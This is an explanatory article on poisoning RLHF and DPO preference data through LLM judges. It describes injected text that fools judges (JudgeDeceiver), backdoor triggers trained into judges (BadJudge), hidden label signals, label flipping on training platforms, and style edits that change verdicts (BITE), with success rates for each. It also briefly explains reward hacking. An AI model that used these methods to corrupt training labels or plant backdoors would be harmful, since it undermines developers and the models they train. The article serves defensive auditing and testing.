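# Poisoning preference data through LLM judges: how ordinary wording can corrupt the labels used in RLHF and DPO

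## How an LLM judge turns text into training preferences

A preference dataset consists of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Late in training, once a language model can already follow instructions, developers use these pairs to make its answers more like the chosen ones. People used to supply most of the labels, but in many datasets another language model, called an LLM judge, now compares the responses and picks the better one. Anyone who can influence the text the judge reads can therefore sway its choice, sometimes with wording that looks ordinary, and the wrong choice becomes a training label. Researchers call the deliberate corruption of training data poisoning. Here the attacker causes the judge to produce wrong labels, without altering any that are already stored.

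Using LLM judges to label preferences grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices as a numerical score, and the language model being trained, called the policy, learns to write answers that score well. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model makes the comparisons instead. The reason for the change is mostly money. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the move to LLM judges to the rising expense of human annotation at scale, and *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that the developers of a Cantonese model collected no human preference labels because they lacked the resources.

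People compared the 169,000 pairs of dialogues in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, according to *TPMM-DPO* (2026), but a judge can label everything again whenever the model changes. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese group that builds open models, describes one dataset of 154,561 pairs for the group's 8-billion-parameter model and another of 144,131 pairs for its 32-billion-parameter model, each made from that model's own answers. Few groups could pay people to label that many pairs twice. People still supply the rubric, the written criteria that the judge must apply.

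### One prompt, four answers, one pair

To build preference data for LLM-jp-4, the developers take a prompt, usually at random from the data they had already used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT, which is training on example answers), and have the fine-tuned model answer it four times. The judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, scores each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 10 in whole numbers, under a rubric that names usefulness, relevance, correctness, depth, creativity and specificity. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response. If several answers tie for lowest, the developers take up to two of them, so one prompt can yield two pairs. They keep a pair only if the chosen answer scores above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the rejected one, and neither answer is more than one and a half times as long as the other. Safety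 prompts have a separate rubric, a scale from 1 to 5 and looser thresholds.

Suppose the four scores are 9, 7, 7 and 4. The pair then consists of the 9 as the chosen response and the 4 as the rejected one, and the two 7s are dropped. Now suppose that some feature of the weakest answer's wording leads the judge to give it a 10 instead of a 4. The worst answer becomes the chosen response and both 7s become candidates for rejection, so the prompt can yield two label flips, meaning pairs whose chosen and rejected responses are the wrong way round. The thresholds don't prevent this because they use the same corrupted scores. The length rule might remove the pairs, but only if the responses' lengths happen to violate it.

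Some developers combine the judge's scores with properties that a program can measure. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, the judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scores four candidates per prompt, and a weighted formula combines those scores with the language of the model's reasoning and the lengths of the reasoning and the response. From 60,850 prompts, this produced 12,204 preference pairs for the smaller of two models and 14,679 for the larger. Such a formula reduces the effect of the judge's errors without eliminating it, and the size of the reduction depends on the weights.

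### Scoring one answer against comparing two

A judge that scores answers one at a time works in what Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey of the security literature, call the pointwise mode. In the pairwise mode it sees two answers and names the better. (With more than two at once the survey speaks of listwise judging, which returns a ranking.) Ding and colleagues define a pairwise judge roughly as

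$$\ell = J(x, y_1, y_2 \mid \mathcal{R})$$

where $J$ is a language model with fixed parameters, $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $\mathcal{R}$ is the rubric, and the label $\ell$ is one of the two possible orderings. All four inputs are text, and somebody or some model wrote each of them.

Pointwise scoring of four answers takes four readings, while comparing every pair takes six. Pointwise scores also let a developer set a threshold. *Thomson* (2026), on the continual training of large models, describes a pairwise pipeline. A pool of open-weight models answers each prompt, and the judge compares the answers in pairs, using subject-specific criteria and the original answer as a reference. The answer with the most wins becomes the chosen response. The runner-up is normally the rejected one, but if the model being trained answered and came third or lower, its answer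 is rejected instead. The developers exclude models in the judge's own family from the pool because judges can favour answers from related models. When the runner-up is rejected, a small shift in the judge's assessments is enough to swap it with the winner, since the two rank next to each other. If the best answer is paired with the worst, as in LLM-jp-4, a full swap takes a larger shift, though one overrated answer can still become the chosen response.

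The order of the answers can decide a pairwise judge's verdict. The usual remedy is to ask twice, with the order swapped. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) reports an experiment in which a judge compared each of 382 pairs twice and the experimenters kept only the 307 on which both verdicts agreed, dropping about one pair in five. Double judging removes verdicts that depend on position, but not verdicts swayed by a phrase, because the phrase is there both times.

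### What the label does in training

A reward model turns comparisons into scores by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for the outcome of paired contests. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, slightly simplified, the probability that response $y_1$ beats response $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

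Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the two responses, with $r(x,y)$ denoting the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. To train the reward model, a developer adjusts its parameters $\phi$ to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. This loss falls as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point.

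Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the policy that would be the best possible answer to that reinforcement-learning problem and solve for the reward. It comes out as $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes a response than the starting model did, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between two responses to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

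$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h(y_w) - \beta\, h(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over the preference pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. $h(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that DPO still learns a reward model at its core, so the labels remain just as important.

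For a prompt with a correct answer A and a wrong answer B, let $S$ be the whole expression inside $\sigma$ when A is the chosen response. Flipping the label swaps the expression's two terms, so $S$ becomes $-S$ and the loss changes from $-\log\sigma(S)$ to $-\log\sigma(-S)$. *RE-PO* (2025) writes out this substitution in full. In the table below, $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so $S$ is 0. "Later" is a point at which training has raised the log-probability of A by 5 and lowered that of B by 5, so $S$ is 1. The push is the weight with which one training step raises (+) or lowers (−) the log-probability of each answer.

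| Policy | Stored label | Loss | Push on A | Push on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, S = 0 | A chosen | 0.693 | +0.050 | −0.050 |
| Start, S = 0 | B chosen | 0.693 | −0.050 | +0.050 |
| Later, S = 1 | A chosen | 0.313 | +0.027 | −0.027 |
| Later, S = 1 | B chosen | 1.313 | −0.073 | +0.073 |

At the start a flipped pair does exactly as much harm as a correct pair does good. Later it pushes 2.7 times as hard as the correct label would, because DPO gives most weight to the pairs on which the policy disagrees with the label. The weighting has a purpose, since without it, as Rafailov and colleagues found, the model can degenerate. It also means that a policy which has learned the right lesson elsewhere gets its strongest corrections from the labels that are wrong. (All responses share the same parameters, so the real probabilities will not move by precisely these proportions.)

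In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs of texts from the Olmo 3 project. They used the same pairs in two separate runs, one with the original labels and one with every label reversed, and measured how often the model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. The rate was about 12% before training. Training on the original labels raised it to 35%, while training on the reversed labels lowered it to 0.6%. Swapping the labels inverts whatever contrast there is between the preferred and rejected texts, including contrasts that nobody meant to teach, and in this case it happened to remove a fault.

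Relatively few preference pairs can change a small model. In the experiment with double judging, a model with 0.6 billion parameters was trained on 89 pairs in four and a half minutes of computing. In 24 blind comparisons with its earlier self, the trained model won 18, lost 2 and tied 4. Both the test and the model were tiny, and the effect of a given share of wrong labels on a large training run is a separate question that is harder to answer.

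### Who wrote the responses, and which model judged them

UltraFeedback (2023) set the pattern for open datasets of this kind. It took prompts from public sources, including ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared conversations, and gathered four responses to each from several models, 256,000 in all. GPT-4 then scored the responses. Many developers use a later version that keeps only one pair of responses per prompt. When training on that version, it is worth fixing the exact revision of the files, as *SP²DPO* (2026) does, to exclude earlier, contaminated revisions.

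Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a current and unusually well-documented example. Its preference data for the non-reasoning "Instruct" models comprise about 260,000 pairs. According to Blank and colleagues, 125,000 of these were labeled without a judge. A large model, Qwen3 32B, wrote the chosen response and a very small one, Qwen3 0.6B, wrote the rejected one, on the assumption that the large model writes better responses. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 open models. The last 10,000 are multi-turn conversations. This division matters to anyone auditing the set because wording that sways a judge can corrupt only the labels that a judge assigned.

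*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that, to build the judged half, the developers first updated the older recipe with a better judge and better models to write the responses. The average score on their development benchmarks was 55.4, against 55.5 with the previous generation's data. They suspected that the responses had all become too good to differ, so they made sure that the pool always included weak models, which raised the average to 56.3. Using the worst response as the rejected one raised it to 57.4, and adding the unjudged pairs raised it to 60.4. The gain seems real, but picking the responses with the highest and lowest scores also picks the ones the judge most overrated or underrated, which matters for poisoning.

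The same developers report that judges such as theirs tend to prefer longer responses, and they limited the difference in length to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data. Biases differ between judges, so they have to be measured for each one. *CantoneseLLM v2* compared answers written under an instruction to be verbose with plain ones, and its judge preferred the plain answer on 54.2% of prompts and the verbose one on 19.9%.

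A judge's own preferences can also reach the trained model. In Tülu 3, an open project, GPT-4o rated answers from 22 models, and the top-rated answer became the chosen one. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) found that DPO on those data moved the model's choice of brands towards GPT-4o's by 8 percentage points (90% interval 2 to 14) in cases where GPT-4o's recommendation differed from the base model's favourite. This evidence is only suggestive, because the interval is wide and the experiment had to use a later release of GPT-4o than the one that labelled the data.

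The pools of models that write responses are growing. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) draws responses from 30 models in 12 families. Datasets also reuse prompts from earlier datasets. The Olmo 3 set takes 22,303 of its prompts from UltraFeedback and 30,248 from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot.

The operator of such a pipeline chooses the judge and usually the rubric, but much of the text the judge reads comes from members of the public, older datasets and models trained by other organisations. The judge reads its input as one stretch of text and returns a number or a choice, which doesn't show whether it was responding to quality or to a turn of phrase. The dataset then records only which response the judge preferred. The standard DPO loss therefore treats a pair scored 9 to 4 the same as a pair scored 9 to 7, with no term for how sure the judge was or what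 influenced its choice.

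## Who can change the text the judge reads, and what access each needs

To corrupt a judge's labels from outside, an attacker has to get text in front of the judge. This is easy for a company whose model supplies candidate responses (the answers the judge scores or compares), because the judge reads that model's output directly. Someone who posts a web page can only hope that a model will repeat its text in a response. Security researchers describe such differences in a threat model, which sets out what an attacker wants, what they know about the target, and what they can and cannot change.

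### What the attacker wants and knows

An attacker may want to promote a style of writing, or an entity such as a brand or a politician. A supplier may want its own model's answers to win, so that other developers' models learn to imitate them. Others may just want to spoil the dataset. Promotion can require fewer wrong verdicts, because an attacker who cares about one brand needs them only on prompts where that brand could come up.

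The attacker in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) can rewrite their own response but cannot change the judge's instructions or parameters, intercept data on its way to the judge, or see the competing answers. The same limits fit a person who supplies responses to a preference dataset, and that person also cannot edit a label after the judge assigns it.

Much of what an attacker needs to know is public. The LLM-jp-4 developers named their judge, gpt-oss-120b, and the qualities its rubric rewards, and anyone can download that model and practise on it. The developers of CantoneseLLM v2 used Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose weights aren't public, but an attacker doesn't always need weights. In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who sees only the judge's scores, gets 25 queries, and changes an answer's style while keeping its meaning. They say such edits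 could corrupt preference datasets, among other things. Developers usually publish documentation after labelling ends, so it helps an attacker more with a dataset's next version than with the one it describes.

### Ways into the judge's input

The most direct way to change what the judge reads is to supply candidate responses. Olmo 3 and ActiveUltraFeedback both draw on large pools of models, so a company that releases a popular open model may end up supplying answers for somebody else's dataset, and could plant a feature in all of them. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on examples that all contained a chosen feature, and checked by hand that the model then produced it every time. They had also trained their judge to reward the feature. An ordinary supplier can't train the judge, so it would have to find wording that the judge already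 rewards. It also doesn't know which prompts will be used or whether the developer will pick its model. In the LLM-jp-4 pipeline, the model being trained writes all four answers, so an outside supplier can't contribute any at that step.

Someone who contributes to a public dataset can choose the exact wording of both prompts and responses. Relabelling the data with a new judge replaces the contributor's labels, including any flipped by hand, but keeps the contributor's text, which may still sway the new judge. A developer who keeps only the prompts and has other models write new responses, as the Olmo 3 developers did with UltraFeedback and WildChat, also discards any wording the contributor planted in the responses.

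An attacker who can change only the prompts has weaker control over the verdict. The judge reads the same prompt beside both answers, so a prompt can cause a wrong verdict only by making the answers differ in a way that the judge misreads. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) studies an ordinary chatbot user who chooses the prompts and rates the model's replies, which are then used with the ratings as training data. If the developer replaces the user's ratings with a judge's, the user can still choose the prompts but no longer controls the labels, which are a large part of the attack.

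An attacker who can only publish web text is even further from the judge. A developer has to collect the text, and a model has to learn it or look it up and then repeat enough of it for the wording to affect the judge. The early steps can be cheap. According to *SAGE* (2026), earlier research found that anyone who bought the expired domains still listed in LAION-400M, a dataset gathered from the web, could have taken control of 0.01% of it, or about 40,000 of its 400 million items. But an attacker who controls a page has only indirect influence over what a model writes, and doesn't run any of the models between the page and the judge.

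Editing the rubric usually requires access inside the organisation or to a template that several projects share. One edit then applies to every pair judged under that rubric. Tampering with the judge's training likewise applies to every pair it judges.

| Way in | What the attacker writes | What they need to know about the judge | Queries to the judge | Who plausibly has the access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
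| Candidate responses in ordinary wording | The style and phrasing of their own answers | Its known biases, or its scores | None, or a few dozen | Supplier of a model in the response pool |
| Candidate responses with computed text | A short sequence added to a known answer | Its weights and instructions | Many, on the attacker's own copy | Skilled contributor, if the judge is an open model |
| Public dataset | Prompts and whole responses | Ideally, which model will judge them | None, or a few on the same model | Uploader or maintainer |
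| Prompts | Prompts only | Little | None | User of a chatbot whose conversations become data |
| Web text | Pages that models may repeat | Little | None | Site owner, or buyer of a lapsed domain |
| Rubric | The judge's criteria | The current rubric | A few, to check the effect | Employee, contractor, maintainer of a shared template |
| Judge's training | Training examples, labels or weights | How its developer trains it | None once the change is in place | Annotator, publisher of a downloadable judge, insider |

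The last column is a judgement about who could gain access. Researchers carried out the attacks on judges and preference data described here in experiments, using models and data they had set up themselves. None of those experiments documents an outsider corrupting a preference dataset that a developer then used, so an auditor can't use them to estimate how common the problem is.

### JudgeDeceiver and the five pairs

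Shi, Huang and colleagues (2024) built and tested JudgeDeceiver, the best-known attack on a judge through a candidate response, in *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge*. It computes a short piece of text that, when added to an answer, leads the judge to pick that answer. The attacker must know the prompt, the answer to promote, and the judge's instructions and weights. They don't need to know the competing answers, how many there are, or where their own answer will appear among them. They need the weights to compute the judge's gradients, which indicate how a change to the text would alter the probability of the verdict they want.

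In the main tests, the researchers added 20 tokens of text, computed separately for each prompt and answer. They used ten questions from each of two benchmarks, deliberately bad answers written by GPT-3.5, and four open judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On average the judges picked the bad answer in 88% to 99% of comparisons, depending on the judge and the benchmark. They picked it in both orders 79% to 98% of the time, so asking twice with the answers swapped would have missed most of the wrong verdicts.

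Plain handwritten instructions to prefer the bad answer did far worse. In the best case, the judge picked the bad answer 41% of the time, but it had already done so 34% of the time with nothing added.

Shi and colleagues then tried the attack on labelling for RLAIF. They took five preference pairs from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset and tried to make the judge prefer the rejected response in each. The judge compared that response, one at a time, with ten good answers, which were the original chosen response and nine written by language models. It never picked the rejected response without the added text, but with the text it did so 95% of the time for two of the pairs and 100% for the other three. If the judge saw each comparison in both orders, it gave 20 verdicts per pair, so 95% means it picked the rejected response in 19 of them.

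In a real dataset, each of those verdicts would have flipped a label. Shi and colleagues did not train a reward model or policy on the resulting labels, so the experiment is evidence that an attacker can flip labels this way, but it doesn't show how much harm the flips would do. The sample is also small, with only five pairs, each with its own tailor-made text.

JudgeDeceiver would be hard to use against a current pipeline such as LLM-jp-4's. The attacker could easily get the judge's weights, but the model being trained writes new answers, so nobody can compute text for a particular answer beforehand. The judge also scores answers one at a time, whereas JudgeDeceiver targets verdicts that name a winner. An old public dataset that someone plans to relabel with a pairwise judge would be a better target, since anyone can read its prompts and responses. Pairwise labelling is also easier to attack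 because there is only one rival response. In a test with one judge, success fell from 98% to 79% when the attacker had prepared for four candidates and the judge saw five.

The attacker may not need the weights of the judge actually in use. Shi and colleagues computed text on one model and tried it on others:

| Judge | Text computed on Llama-2-7B | Text computed on Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 51% | 88% |
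| Mistral Large | 16% | 91% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 44% | 51% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 39% | 86% |
| GPT-3.5 | 33% | 70% |
| GPT-4 | 5% | 79% |

The figures are the share of comparisons in which the judge picked the bad answer. Transfer depended heavily on the model the attacker started from, and closed judges were not necessarily safe. All of these judges date from 2024 or earlier, so a developer using a newer one would have to test it. JudgeDeceiver selects tokens for their effect on the judge, with some pressure to keep the text predictable, so the result isn't ordinary wording. Even so, filters that look for unpredictable text missed many of the altered answers.

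### Tampering with the judge

An attacker with access to the judge's training can teach the judge to favor a chosen feature, so they don't have to discover what it already favors. *BadJudge* studies backdoors, which are hidden responses to a particular feature, called a trigger, that a model learns from corrupted training data. The attacker trains the judge to favor answers containing the trigger, then has their own model put the trigger in its answers. This requires access to both the judge's training and the candidate responses.

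Tong and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter judge that scores answers from 1 to 5, and corrupted 10% of its training data. They defined three levels of access: minimal, partial and full. An attacker with minimal access, such as someone who plants text on the web, controls the wording of some examples but not their labels or which of them end up in the training set. An attacker with partial access, such as a malicious annotator, also controls the labels. An attacker with full access, such as someone who publishes a finished judge for others to download, also chooses which examples to corrupt. The table gives the attacker's average score before and after corruption for three kinds of trigger.

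| Access | Rare word | Writing style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 1.31 → 2.33 | 1.55 → 1.24 | 1.39 → 1.34 |
| Partial | 1.35 → 2.96 | 2.38 → 4.62 | 1.38 → 1.70 |
| Full | 1.51 → 4.90 | 1.77 → 4.00 | 1.77 → 4.71 |

With minimal access, the attacker can't choose labels, so the researchers added the trigger to examples that already had top scores. The rare word raised the attacker's score by about one point on a five-point scale, which appears to be the "20% score inflation" in the paper's abstract, but only 1.25% of answers got full marks. The two triggers that would pass as normal prose didn't raise the score.

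With partial access, the style trigger earned full marks 85% of the time, but the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini on clean answers fell from 42.5% to 23.8%. An operator who tracks agreement with a second judge might well notice that drop. With full access, the rare word earned full marks 94% of the time, and agreement stayed about the same.

More access didn't help in every test. When the researchers trained a pairwise judge instead, the attacker's win rate rose from 19% to 31% with minimal access, fell from 28% to 25% with partial access, and rose from 23% to 95% with full access.

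When Tong and colleagues corrupted only 1% of the data, again with full access, the average score still rose from about 1.4 to 4.6. (The paper gives the share of top marks as 81.2% in its results and 76.4% in its introduction.) With full access, triggers outside the response also worked, earning top marks 60% of the time when placed in the prompt and 67.5% when placed in the rubric.

For most dataset builders, the practical risk depends on where the judge came from. A specialised judge that a stranger fine-tuned and uploaded carries the full-access risk. Someone who plants text on the web, hoping to affect a major developer's next model, is in a much weaker position. The expired domains would have given an attacker 0.01% of a dataset, which is a hundredth of the lowest share that Tong and colleagues tested, and they tested that share only with full access.

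A hidden instruction can have some of the same effects without retraining the judge. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral 7-billion-parameter model write five lists of numbers for each prompt. The judge was a copy of the same model, told that it loved a certain animal. The researchers measured how much this instruction raised the probability the judge gave each list, then made the list with the largest increase the chosen response and the one with the smallest the rejected response. After training on these pairs, which contained only numbers, the neutral model favoured the judge's animal more than a control model did. Training on reversed labels had the opposite effect. The results were clearer for cats and lions than for pandas.

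The main version of that experiment requires the judge's token probabilities, and the researchers made only a preliminary attempt with a judge that writes out its verdict. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) looked for the same effect in reinforcement learning, using a judge to score each answer and student models of 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. They found it in 17 of 48 set-ups at their stricter statistical threshold. Most of the shifts were small, and they detected none when the judge came from a different model family. This is a weak reason to prefer a judge unrelated to the policy, since Kim and Choi caution that an effect they didn't detect may still exist.

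### Attacks that go around the judge

Most research on poisoned preference data assumes the attacker can change the labels. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025), the attacker can reverse any label, at a cost, but cannot change the prompts or responses. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) also assumes a fixed dataset in which the attacker chooses which comparisons to reverse. Someone who writes text for an LLM judge to read controls that text but cannot set the labels directly. Their wording causes wrong verdicts only where it appears and happens to sway the judge, and those may not be the comparisons where a reversed label does the most damage.

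The difference also affects repair. If somebody altered stored labels, the operator can find the changes by comparing the dataset with an earlier copy. That comparison won't reveal labels the judge got wrong because of wording, since they were wrong when first recorded.

An attacker who contributes finished pairs controls the prompt, both responses and the label. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, describe earlier attacks in which such pairs teach a reward model to favour text containing chosen keywords. *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports training a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model for five passes over preference data, 8% of it poisoned. The attacker's planted answers persisted throughout, and accuracy on clean inputs stayed high. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) considers an adversary who uses the same trigger to corrupt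 supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning in turn. If an attacker's pairs depend on false labels, a sound judge can correct those labels by relabelling the pairs.

The attacker in *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of text-to-image models, has nearly the same access as someone who writes text that an LLM judge reads. They submit pairs of images, and human annotators decide which is better. The annotators correctly judge what they see, but the harm comes from features that the model's image encoder detects and people don't notice, so relabelling wouldn't help.

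In Entezami and Naseh's attack, the attacker runs the training platform. A user who wants to reduce hate speech uploads a preference dataset. The platform uses a classifier to find the pairs that contain hate speech, flips their labels, and trains the reward model and the policy on the altered data. The user's copy is unchanged, so inspecting it would not reveal the attack. The experiment used 6,192 pairs from the Helpful and Harmless data, and the classifier marked a quarter of them as containing hate speech. Flipping all of those lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.7% to 59.1% and another's from 66.7% to 63.4%.

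Flipping only a quarter of the marked pairs, about 6% of the dataset, lowered the two reward models' accuracy by 2.1 and 1.0 percentage points. Entezami and Naseh still report clear changes in the policies they trained with the first of these models, so overall accuracy is a poor way to detect an attack on one topic. The policies were versions of GPT-2 with fewer than a billion parameters, and a clean reward model, not people, scored their answers. Those scores generally fell after the attack, but not in the same way for every model.

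Reward hacking involves no attacker. A policy in training finds outputs that score well without being good, and further training reinforces them. In the dataset, an overrated phrase looks the same whether a supplier planted it or the policy found it, but its history may differ. A planted phrase should be concentrated in one supplier's responses or one contributed source from the beginning. A phrase the policy found should appear in the policy's own answers and spread from one round of training to the next. An auditor can check for either pattern only if the dataset records which model wrote each response and when.

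## Testing whether ordinary wording changes the judge's verdict

Before using a judge to label data, a developer can test how easily wording sways it. The developer starts with pairs of answers whose ranking is known, because people have checked them or one answer is right and the other wrong. The developer then rewrites the worse answer without changing what it claims, asks the judge again, and counts how often the verdict changes. The new text counts as benign wording if it reads as ordinary and gives the judge no instruction, yet changes the verdict.

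Researchers have tested this in several ways, and their results range from almost no effect to success rates above 90%. They changed different parts of the answer and counted different outcomes, and few of their figures measure the share of labels that would flip.

### Setting up the test

A pairwise judge has to give four verdicts on each pair, because it must see both the original and the edited version in both orders. If the judge picks the worse answer in either order of the original, the developer should count that failure separately, since the edit didn't cause it. On the remaining pairs, an edit has flipped the label if the judge now picks the worse answer in both orders. If the verdict now depends on the order, a developer who runs the judge in both orders and drops disagreements loses the pair, while one who runs it once, in a random order, will record the wrong label about half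 the time.

Judges can also give different verdicts on identical text, so it helps to judge the unedited pairs twice and count how many verdicts change. Another useful control is to make the same edit to both answers. If the judge then picks the better answer again, the wording matters only when just one answer has it. This is more likely when the answers come from a pool of models from many suppliers than when one model writes them all.

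Small tests can be falsely reassuring. If none of 50 usable pairs flip, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. If 10 of 200 flip, the measured rate is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 9%. Trying eight kinds of edit on 200 pairs takes 3,600 verdicts, which most developers can afford. Anyone who tries many wordings and reports the most effective one should test it again on fresh pairs, because the highest of many noisy results is usually an overestimate.

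For a judge that scores answers one at a time, a raised score and a flipped preference are different outcomes. Suppose the better answer scores 8 and the worse one 6, and the developer uses LLM-jp-4's thresholds, under which the chosen answer must score above 6 and lead by at least 2 points. An edit then raises the worse answer's score:

| Worse answer's new score | Has its score risen? | Which answer leads? | What enters the dataset |
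|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | No | The better one | A correct pair |
| 7 | Yes | The better one | Nothing |
| 8 | Yes | Neither | Nothing |
| 9 | Yes | The worse one | Nothing |
| 10 | Yes | The worse one | A flipped pair |

The attacker succeeds in four of these five cases if success means raising the score, but only one of the four produces a wrong label. In the other three, the developer loses a correct pair. Without the 2-point rule, a score of 9 would also flip the label.

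It also matters whether the new text replaces the answer or is added to it. Replacing the whole answer with a phrase tests whether the judge will accept an empty response, while adding the phrase to a wrong answer tests whether wording can outweigh a visible mistake. The second test is closer to real preference data, where candidate responses are usually complete answers. LLM-jp-4's length rule, for example, would discard a pair in which one response was a single word and the other a paragraph.

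### Eight kinds of style edit

The most thorough test of style is BITE, the 25-query attack by Yang and colleagues. It uses eight kinds of edit, all based on biases that earlier research found in LLM judges. A small language model makes the edits, and BITE uses the judge's scores to decide which kind to try next. The table's last column gives GPT-5's rating of how well each kind of edit preserved the answer's meaning, on a scale from −1 to 1.

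| Edit | What it does to the answer | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Adds redundant sentences | 1.000 |
| JSON | Recasts the answer as structured data | 1.000 |
| Markdown | Adds light formatting, such as bold type or a heading | 0.991 |
| Emoji | Adds an emoji | 0.986 |
| Distraction | Works in an irrelevant aside | 0.950 |
| Bandwagon | Claims that many people approve of the answer | 0.940 |
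| Sentiment | Makes the tone cheerful | 0.887 |
| Authority | Adds a reference to an invented book | 0.717 |

Yang and colleagues tested BITE on two public sets of chatbot prompts, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto, and on a benchmark of automated peer review. Judges scored single answers from 1 to 9. In pairwise tests, the judges compared the edited answer with a reference answer in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results.

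| Judge | Average gain, chatbot prompts | Peer-review score before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 2.01 | 6.01 → 6.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.91 | 5.67 → 7.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.73 | 5.28 → 7.44 |
| o3-mini | 1.36 | 7.43 → 7.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.35 | 7.90 → 8.38 |

The gains in the middle column seem to mix points on the 9-point scale with the smaller numbers used for pairwise verdicts. In a separate test with Qwen3-235B, BITE gained 2.69 when the judge scored answers and 1.42 when it compared them, and the 2.01 in the table lies between the two. Qwen3-235B was the easiest judge to sway on chatbot prompts, but BITE gained only half a point with it on peer review, so a developer should test a judge on the kind of prompts it will label.

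On AlpacaEval, the average score rose from 6.35 to 8.55, while the standard deviation fell from 2.72 to 1.31. The scores moved closer together, so the answers that started low must have gained more than those that started high, which had less room to rise on a scale that stops at 9. Preference labelling depends on the difference between high and low scores, and the edits removed much of that difference.

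BITE beat all eight rival attacks on all five judges. However, five of the rivals, including plain instructions hidden in the answer, got one attempt each, while BITE got 25 and kept its best. A fairer comparison is with a version of BITE that chose edits at random and also kept the best of 25. In direct comparisons, BITE's final answers scored only 0.105 higher on average than that version's. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from trying many edits and keeping whichever scored best, and the learning seems to add little. Some of the gain may also be luck, because the highest of 25 scores from an inconsistent judge will be too high even if the edits do nothing.

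### How often the preference changed

The pairwise results matter more than the score gains for building preference data. The table shows the share of comparisons in which the verdict changed in the attacker's favour. "Objective" questions have factual answers, and "subjective" questions are open-ended.

| Method | AlpacaEval, objective | AlpacaEval, subjective | Arena-Hard, objective | Arena-Hard, subjective |
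|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rewrite, no feedback | 32.7% | 27.7% | 54.0% | 39.9% |
| Repeated rewrites, best kept | 49.5% | 45.6% | 69.6% | 53.1% |
| Random style edits, best kept | 64.7% | 61.8% | 69.3% | 74.9% |
| BITE | 69.5% | 65.0% | 76.9% | 79.4% |

When the judge scored single answers, BITE raised the score by at least one point, which the paper counted as a success, on about 96% of objective questions in both sets. Elsewhere the same paper counts any rise as a success, so a quoted success rate could use either definition. Success rates are lower in pairwise comparisons, as expected, because the edited answer has to beat a rival.

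The first row is the most worrying for dataset builders. In that baseline, a language model rewrote the answer once, with instructions to make it clearer and more helpful without changing its meaning or adding facts. The model got no feedback from the judge, and the attacker didn't need to know which judge would be used, yet 28% to 54% of verdicts changed. Any supplier of candidate responses could do this, and many honest suppliers presumably polish their models' prose already.

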